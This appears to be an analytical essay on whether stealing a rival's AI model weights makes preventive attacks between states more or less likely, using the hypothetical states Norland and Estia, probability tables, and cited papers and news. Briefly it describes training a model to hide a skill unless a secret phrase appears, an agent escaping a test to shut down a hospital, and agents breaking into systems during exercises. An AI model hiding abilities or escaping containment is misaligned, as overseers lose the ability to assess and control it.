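In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic wrote that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if Norland finishes assessing a copy six months after Estia trained the model, Estia's latest models can complete tasks about 2.8 times (2^(6/4)) as long as Norland's findings suggest.

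Norland can allow for this if it knows the rate, but the rate may change. For a stolen model that can do ten-hour tasks, the table shows what Estia's best model could do later if the doubling time were seven, four or three months.

| Age of the copy | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 hours | 17 hours | 20 hours |
| 6 months | 18 hours | 28 hours | 40 hours |
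| 12 months | 33 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours |
| 24 months | 108 hours | 640 hours | 2,560 hours |

After six months, the highest figure is about twice the lowest. After two years without a new copy, it is about 24 times the lowest, so a planner who assumes the worst has much more to fear. This supports the claim that a state grows more afraid after it loses access.

A single theft reassures Norland only for a while, so Norland would have to keep stealing. If it takes a new copy every six months and each theft has a 10 percent chance of exposure, there is a 47 percent chance that Estia will catch it at least once in three years, which may cause a crisis.

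Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. Estia's models might go from ten-hour to 28-hour tasks and still be unable to break into Norland's air defenses, or they might gain that ability at 11 hours. A sudden breakthrough might not match any of the three columns.

### Why a failed test proves little

A model's test score depends partly on the software around it, which may let it take notes, use tools or choose which parts of a long record to keep in view. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, gives an extreme example in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

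A thief who took only the weights might see something like the lower score and never learn of the higher one. Norland's engineers could write better software themselves, perhaps even better than Estia's, but they couldn't tell when they had reached the limit of what the model could do.

If the stolen model breaks into the replica network, Norland knows that it can, but if it fails, Norland knows only that its engineers didn't get it to succeed. Alarming results from a stolen model are therefore more reliable than reassuring ones. This is a problem for the argument that spying makes a preventive attack less likely, which depends on reassuring results.

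How much a failed search reassures Norland depends on how much it trusts its engineers to find a dangerous ability. Suppose its leaders put the chance that Estia's program is dangerous at 40 percent and, as in the earlier threshold example, attack if the chance is above 25 percent. If the engineers would find a dangerous ability 70 percent of the time when there is one, and never report one that isn't there, a failed search lowers the chance to 17 percent and Norland waits. If they would find it only 40 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 29 percent and Norland attacks. With these numbers, Norland waits after a failed search only if its leaders think the engineers had at least a 50 percent chance of finding a dangerous ability.

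The file may also be misleading. Norland's spies may have taken an old version, or one that Estia planted for them. Estia could train a model to hide a skill, for example by failing at certain tasks unless the request contains a secret phrase. Norland's engineers might bring the skill out with further training, but they might stop looking too early.

Norland can run some checks on the stolen model. If it is worse than the one Estia sells to the public, it is probably old. If it is better than anything on sale and its scores match those in intercepted messages, it is more likely to be genuine. Estia also has no reason to prepare a false file if it doesn't expect a theft. But in the game where spying discouraged Estia from building a dangerous program, it did so only because Estia expected to be watched, and if Estia expects a theft, it can prepare a false file.

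### Arnold's four problems

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China can see enough of each other's AI work. The essay criticizes MAIM, a proposed system of deterrence by sabotage, but its reasons apply to any plan that relies on spying.

Arnold thinks governments may watch the wrong things. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much as chips, computing power and data centers, but they are harder to track. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for an attempt to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new design that needs few chips.

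His example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it for much less than American companies were spending on frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

A copy of the weights would largely solve this problem, because engineers could measure the model's abilities without knowing what went into it. Anyone could test R1 once DeepSeek published its weights. A spy who had obtained a copy a few weeks earlier could have warned Washington.

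A copy would help less with the problem of rapid progress. Arnold worries that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. A government that saw signs of a breakthrough would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking at once. Each side might also fear that the other was about to attack, as in Schelling's story of the burglar.

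An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. Some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviets had a bomb until they saw other evidence. According to the essay, nothing like the filters is likely to reveal the first superintelligence. A stolen model would be the closest equivalent to the dust, but Norland could test it only if its spies had copied the right file in time.

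The number of laboratories is another difficulty. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States working on frontier models, some with several sites, and a few more in allied countries. If the leading model were equally likely to be at any of 12 laboratories and Norland had copies from eight, it would have a one in three chance of having missed the best one. Arnold thinks China has the easier task for now, because security at Western laboratories is lax and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate.

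Finally, Arnold argues that spying can cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. He sees "a fine line" between watching a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get ahead. A government might also spread false information to make its program look less advanced, so that rivals wouldn't sabotage it.

Someone who steals the weights crosses that line whatever the motive, because testing the model requires acquiring it. American officials have shown no sign of tolerating this. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Even if analysts in Beijing wanted a model only to reassure themselves, Washington would have no way to know.

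Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself. This is a fair defense of MAIM, but it doesn't answer Arnold's doubts about spying. If rivals will have a poor view of each other's programs whatever they do, spying reassures them less, and they lose less when their access ends.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to tell each other which kinds of work would provoke sabotage, and to keep clarifying this in regular talks. Their main example is a large number of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. A copy of the weights might show that Estia's model could do this work, but not whether Estia was using it to do so.

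The Modern War Institute makes a point that counts against the argument. It expects AI to make military deception more effective, which would make governments less sure of each other's nuclear strength. They might then build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but they might also be less tempted to strike first because they couldn't be confident of success.

### Cheaper ways to look

Norland can learn a good deal about Estia's AI without stealing anything. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses satellite pictures and public records to estimate how much power large AI data centers can draw. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. An analyst can use such a figure to estimate how much computing power a company has for training models and running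 copies of them, which can't be learned from the weights.

Developers also publish safety reports on many of their models, often with scores on dangerous tasks. A rival can read these reports for free, and they may include tests of versions without the usual refusals. But the developer chooses what to publish, so a suspicious rival will want to test the model directly.

A rival can learn some of this by paying for access. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes an anonymous security researcher who uses frontier models to see how skills such as persuasion and finding software flaws are developing. He worries that defenders will find it harder to anticipate what is coming if fewer people can use the best American systems.

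The main objection to relying on paid access is that customers may not get the best model. A company may hold its best model back because it is unfinished, too expensive to run or too dangerous. According to Axios, the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about safety and national security. Until such models are released, a foreign customer can test only older ones. The company can also offer a version that refuses more requests, or close the customer's account.

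Open-weight models remove some of these difficulties, because the developer lets anyone download the whole file. They also give an idea of how much a rival could learn from a stolen copy. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2026, impressed people in Silicon Valley by matching models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. American engineers could test it as thoroughly as a stolen copy.

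People still disagreed about how far behind China was. Axios cites a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models had largely caught up in quality, while David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every four months, Sacks's range means that the best American models could do tasks 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the best Chinese models could. Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, said China lacked the chips and data to compete. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it quite possible that the Chinese had much better models in private.

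So having the weights of a leading Chinese model did not show Americans how advanced China's AI was. They could learn more from a copy stolen from a laboratory, because it might be one of the private models that Stamos had in mind. They still would not know whether there was a better one elsewhere.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China have also started talking to each other about the dangers of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in September 2026, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. China published nearly the same terms the next day.

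For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked several American experts what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one government might alert the other when an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on what counts as serious. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

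The danger is real. VOA mentions that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

The channel could prevent a misunderstanding that a stolen model might make worse. Suppose an Estian agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital in Norland. Norland's leaders might think Estia had attacked them, and tests on a stolen copy would only confirm that the model could have shut down the hospital. Estia could use the channel to say that the shutdown was an accident and that its engineers were trying to stop the agent. Norland might not believe this, but a prompt warning would be some evidence of good faith, especially if it arrived before Norland had found the cause.

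The two governments have published few details since September. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release (*The Straits Times' US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods might help each side believe the other's published results, but it wouldn't provide those results. A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

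Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted closer coordination on the security risks of AI. The next day, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

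Bessent then said on television that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The agreement was not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Stealing a model wouldn't help with monitoring, because the promise concerns how commanders use AI, not what it can do. The two governments set their next round of talks for 27 November.

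VOA also reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still thought the dialogue could build some confidence. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when tensions were high, depending on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

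### When a stolen copy adds reassurance

Suppose again that Norland's leaders plan on a 40 percent chance that Estia has a dangerous model, and attack if the chance is above 25 percent. They could pay for access to Estia's public model or steal a copy from inside the laboratory. Estia might also let Norland's engineers test a model under supervision, with its refusals switched off, but not take the file away.

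With each method, Norland's chance of finding a dangerous ability depends on whether it is testing Estia's best model and how good its tests are. The percentages in the first two columns are invented.

| Method | Chance that it is Estia's best model | Chance that tests on that model find the ability | Overall chance of finding it | Norland's estimate after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
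| Supervised test | 60% | 90% | 54% | 23% |
| Stolen copy | 80% | 80% | 64% | 19% |

If the tests find nothing, Norland still attacks if it used paid access, but not if it used either of the other methods. If its leaders had started from 30 percent, finding nothing through paid access would have been enough to prevent an attack. If they had started from 60 percent, they would have attacked even after finding nothing in a stolen copy.

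With these numbers, if Norland's initial estimate is between about 31 and 48 percent, a clean result from a stolen copy prevents an attack that paid access would not. A supervised test does the same up to about 42 percent, so theft has an advantage over it only between 42 and 48 percent. Other numbers would give a wider or narrower range. Theft would look better if Norland were sure Estia would never offer its best model for testing, and worse if Norland suspected Estia had planted the file.

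A copy of the weights can therefore reassure leaders in ways that cheaper sources can't, mainly when they fear something specific that the current model might do. If Norland instead fears the model that Estia will have next year, it would learn more from finding out how many chips Estia has set aside to train that model. A recruited employee or an agreed inspection might reveal that number, but the weights would not.

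## How likely an attack on an AI program is, and whether visibility changes it

A stolen copy of a model can prevent an attack only if somebody would otherwise have attacked. Burdette and Demelash examine whether the political effects of the race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt a state to go to war, assuming progress stays fast. After working through three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

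Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses the term "preventive attacks" instead of "preventive war" in this comparison. The wording matters because leaders unwilling to start a war might still order the sabotage of a data center.

### Why an attack is unlikely

Burdette and Demelash base their judgment on four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. An attack is most tempting to leaders who expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first.

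A low estimate is plausible partly because all four variables have to favor an attack at the same time. If each had a 30 percent chance of doing so, and they were independent, the chance that all four did would be under 1 percent. They aren't independent, though. A president who believes that AGI will let its owner disarm every rival will probably also think that conflict is coming and that almost any sacrifice is justified, so the actual chance could be several times higher.

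Some writers think leaders would be wrong to believe that AGI would give a state a decisive military advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even AGI couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or cut its systems off from outside networks. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that armies adapt to each other, which would make an easy victory less likely even for a perfect intelligence, and that preventive conflict over AGI is unlikely if policymakers share this view. But Mueller points out that a state may attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

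The four variables also suggest why a state might fight harder to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state that already has AGI knows what it is worth, while a state trying to stop a rival can only guess. The state with AGI may also be able to use it to plan the attack and limit the retaliation.

This is a problem for the argument that spying makes an attack less likely, because the theft that reassures Norland could also end Estia's monopoly. Suppose that without any theft, Norland has a 2 percent chance of attacking Estia, and Estia has a 4 percent chance of attacking Norland. Norland then steals Estia's model and finds it less dangerous than it feared, so its chance of attacking falls to 1 percent. But Estia discovers the theft, and its chance of attacking rises to 6 percent because it wants to stop Norland from using the model. The chance that either country attacks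 has risen from about 6 percent to about 7. With these numbers, the theft makes peace more likely only if Estia's chance of attacking rises by less than one percentage point. The seven premises don't cover this because they concern only Norland's decision.

### What a better view does to the decision

Spying can correct Norland's forecast of the shift in power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American AI development closely, because China has capable spies and American security probably won't be good enough to keep them out. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) IAPS therefore thinks Chinese leaders' beliefs about whether American AI will leave them powerless depend closely on whether it really will.

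IAPS also mentions that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. Leaders who share this view might not worry much if their spies stole a rival's language model and found that it had very high scores. Their skepticism could be mistaken, and a spy who changed their minds would make an attack more likely.

The same spying can make an attack more likely to succeed. In the earlier threshold example, attacks always worked. If an attack works only with probability *q*, Norland attacks when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose *L* = 100 and *C* = 25, and Norland first sees a 40 percent chance that Estia's program is dangerous and a 50 percent chance that an attack would work. Then *p* × *q* × *L* is 20, so Norland waits. Its spies then find evidence that lowers its estimate of the chance of danger to 30 percent,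 but they also learn where Estia keeps its backups, which raises the chance of success to 90 percent. Now *p* × *q* × *L* is 27, so Norland attacks even though it thinks the program is less likely to be dangerous than before.

Spying might also convince Norland that an attack would fail, by showing how many sites it would have to hit. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the MAIM proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their objection that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

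Estia could make this discouraging discovery more likely by spreading out its data centers and keeping spare copies of its models. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend greater resilience of this general kind for the American AI industry, along with ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. If Estia's program could survive an attack, Estia would have less to fear from the targeting effect, so it could let Norland see more.

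The danger of attacking a nuclear power comes mostly from weapons everyone already knows about, so spying on an AI program changes it less. But an intruder who can read a rival's files may also be able to interfere with its command systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. If Norland had done this to Estia, it would expect weaker retaliation, but Estia would be unaware of the damage and see no reason to back down.

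Leaders judge whether conflict is inevitable mostly by what they believe about their rival's intentions, so a copy of the rival's model weights would do little to change their judgment.

### When nothing marks the moment of danger

Rehman and colleagues also object that under MAIM a government wouldn't know when to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so there may be no single test result that separates a tolerable model from an intolerable one. Rehman and colleagues think each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and often misread what it saw.

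Suppose Estia has no dangerous model and Norland's spies check every month for three years. If each check has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 52 percent. With one check a year, it would be 6 percent. If Norland attacks after any alarm, Estia is much safer when Norland checks less often.

But frequent access also lets Norland wait for a second report. If it attacks only after alarms in two consecutive months, the chance of a mistaken attack falls from 52 percent to about 1.4 percent. This assumes the errors are independent, but a dishonest source or a badly designed test would probably produce the same mistake the next month. Norland's leaders may also decide they can't wait if they think Estia is weeks from superintelligence.

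Mazarr still wants the United States to have the "maximum possible knowledge" of Chinese AI programs. He would combine this with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects, continued American investment in AI, and a broad effort to make American society more resilient, including by hiding and dispersing parts of its AI industry. China would then have American promises but would know less about American AI than Mazarr wants the United States to know about China's. Mueller's essay in the 2025 collection has a similar tension, since it lists both concealing AI facilities and being more open as ways to avert an attack.

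Kreps thinks the greater danger is that governments can't see enough. She writes that in the period before AGI arrives, no government can tell how close the others are. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba with little certainty about each other. She argues that faster progress could be safer because it would shorten the wait for AGI, as long as governments could follow each other's test results and use of computing power.

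Kreps also hopes that AGI would make crises less dangerous. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or a sanction would look to the other side. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might misread each other less. She admits that governments could trust mistaken forecasts too much, and that a country that opens up while its rival stays secretive could be at a disadvantage.

Her historical comparison is weaker for Cuba, because satellites had corrected the American overestimate of Soviet missiles before that crisis, and the correction may have been one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. Uncertainty can also make leaders more cautious, as it did when American officials worried in 1964 that they hadn't found all of China's nuclear plants. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a reprinted summary of a RAND paper, says that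 uncertainty about AGI may add to the pressure for preventive action or may discourage leaders from taking great risks.

Shortening a dangerous period reduces the total risk of an attack only if moving faster doesn't make each year much more dangerous. With a 1 percent chance of an attack each year, the risk over 20 years is about 18 percent. If governments got through the period in three years but the annual chance rose to 5 percent, the total would be about 14 percent. At 8 percent a year, it would be about 22 percent.

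Brundage fears that racing would raise the danger because companies and governments would cut corners on safety and security. He also expects advanced AI much sooner than Kreps does. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while he predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short even if nobody tries to shorten it.

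### When racing teams know each other's progress

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is about teams neglecting safety to win a race. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 for no care to 1 for complete care. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If it isn't safe, everyone suffers a disaster.

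Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any level of skill between 0 and 2, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows even its own skill, both take complete care and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own skill, it sets its level of care at half its skill. A team with a skill of 1.5 then sets its care at 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent risk of disaster if it wins.

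If both teams know both levels of skill, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a care level of 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the other team could win by taking more risk. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely careful.

| Skill of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own skill | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
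| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| Average of all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Estia takes much more risk if it learns that Norland is close behind, but can take its time if it learns that Norland is far behind. In this example, the average risk rises from 0 to 33 percent when each team learns its own skill, and from 33 to 42 percent when each also learns its rival's. A spy in the rival's laboratory would affect only the second, smaller increase.

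If Norland can also use the model it steals, the theft narrows the lead and raises the risk of disaster. When the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.05 and both sides know it, that risk rises from 70 to 95 percent. The two countries could be more careful if each minded the other's victory less.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) say that Armstrong and his colleagues don't explain why the players invest in the race at all. In their own model, two countries each decide whether to speed up their AI work by spending less on reducing risks. If both value coming first more than they fear the risks of hurrying, they will probably hurry. If they fear the risks more, they may still hurry, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

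Both countries in that model have the same information, so it doesn't directly show what a spy would change. But it suggests that stealing an AI model could be useful in a way that is mostly missing from the argument about espionage. Norland's engineers might find that Estia's AI model often fails to follow instructions. If they concluded that any more advanced AI model would be hard to control, Norland might fear the technology more and be more willing to agree to a slowdown. The agreement would last only if Estia shared that fear.

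More information doesn't always make a race more dangerous. In the example above, its effect depends on how close the race is. Abraham and colleagues also cite a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager among recent work on how changing what the players know can promote cooperation.

Two newer models suggest that what the players learn, and when, also matters. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), governments choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If they know exactly how capable an AI must be to become superintelligent, a confident leader may decide to race. If they don't know, neither side can be sure of winning. A spy who told Norland how far Estia had come wouldn't remove this uncertainty, since Estia's own researchers may not know how far they have to go.

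*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that monitoring each other's research slows the race while both sides are still developing AGI, but adds instability near the end. One likely reason is that a state can wait if it sees that its rival is years from finishing, but has reason to rush if the rival is almost done. The paper also finds that a larger shared risk of catastrophe doesn't deter the players, and that they will deploy their AI early in more situations. "Preemption" in the title means deploying AI before the rival does, so the paper isn't about attacks.

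None of these four models lets a country attack its rival. A country that is falling behind can only hurry, take more risks or accept defeat. When the two teams' skills are 1.5 and 0.3 and both teams know it, the leader can be fully careful, so there is no risk of an accident. But the trailing team also knows that it can't win. As Katzke and Futerman argue, a state that can't keep up in a race may try to disrupt its rival's program instead. If the models allowed attacks, the same knowledge that removes the risk of an accident could therefore make an attack more tempting.

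Root's models of the race between the United States and China, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), include sabotage and preemptive strikes. Such models suit the question better because a trailing country can choose between catching up and stopping its rival.

### What players do in simulation games

In a game called Intelligence Rising, teams act out an AI race. There are usually four teams, representing technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers reported that companies in the game tended to race each other, and often gave safety a lower priority internally than they claimed to governments. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying very powerful AI. The developers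 had grown more concerned about this over the years.

The developers also found that disrupting the computer chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. If real attacks had the same effect, an attacker might gain a few months and face a more hostile rival. Leaders who expected this would have less reason to attack, which is one way Burdette and Demelash's second variable could keep the risk low.

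Players often stole model weights, and the victims often didn't notice until late in the game. If real thefts also go unnoticed, they can't discourage the victim from building something dangerous.

These games are weak evidence of how often real governments would attack. A player who orders an air strike doesn't have to worry about dead soldiers or an angry public, and may want the game to end dramatically. The published findings also rely on the impressions of the people who ran the games. The governments that attacked in the games thought they were losing, which seems important because a spy can also tell a real government that it is losing.

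An experiment could test the argument more directly by letting the trailing team examine the leader's model in some sessions but not in others. If 20 percent of trailing teams attacked without access and 10 percent attacked with it, researchers would need about 200 sessions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.
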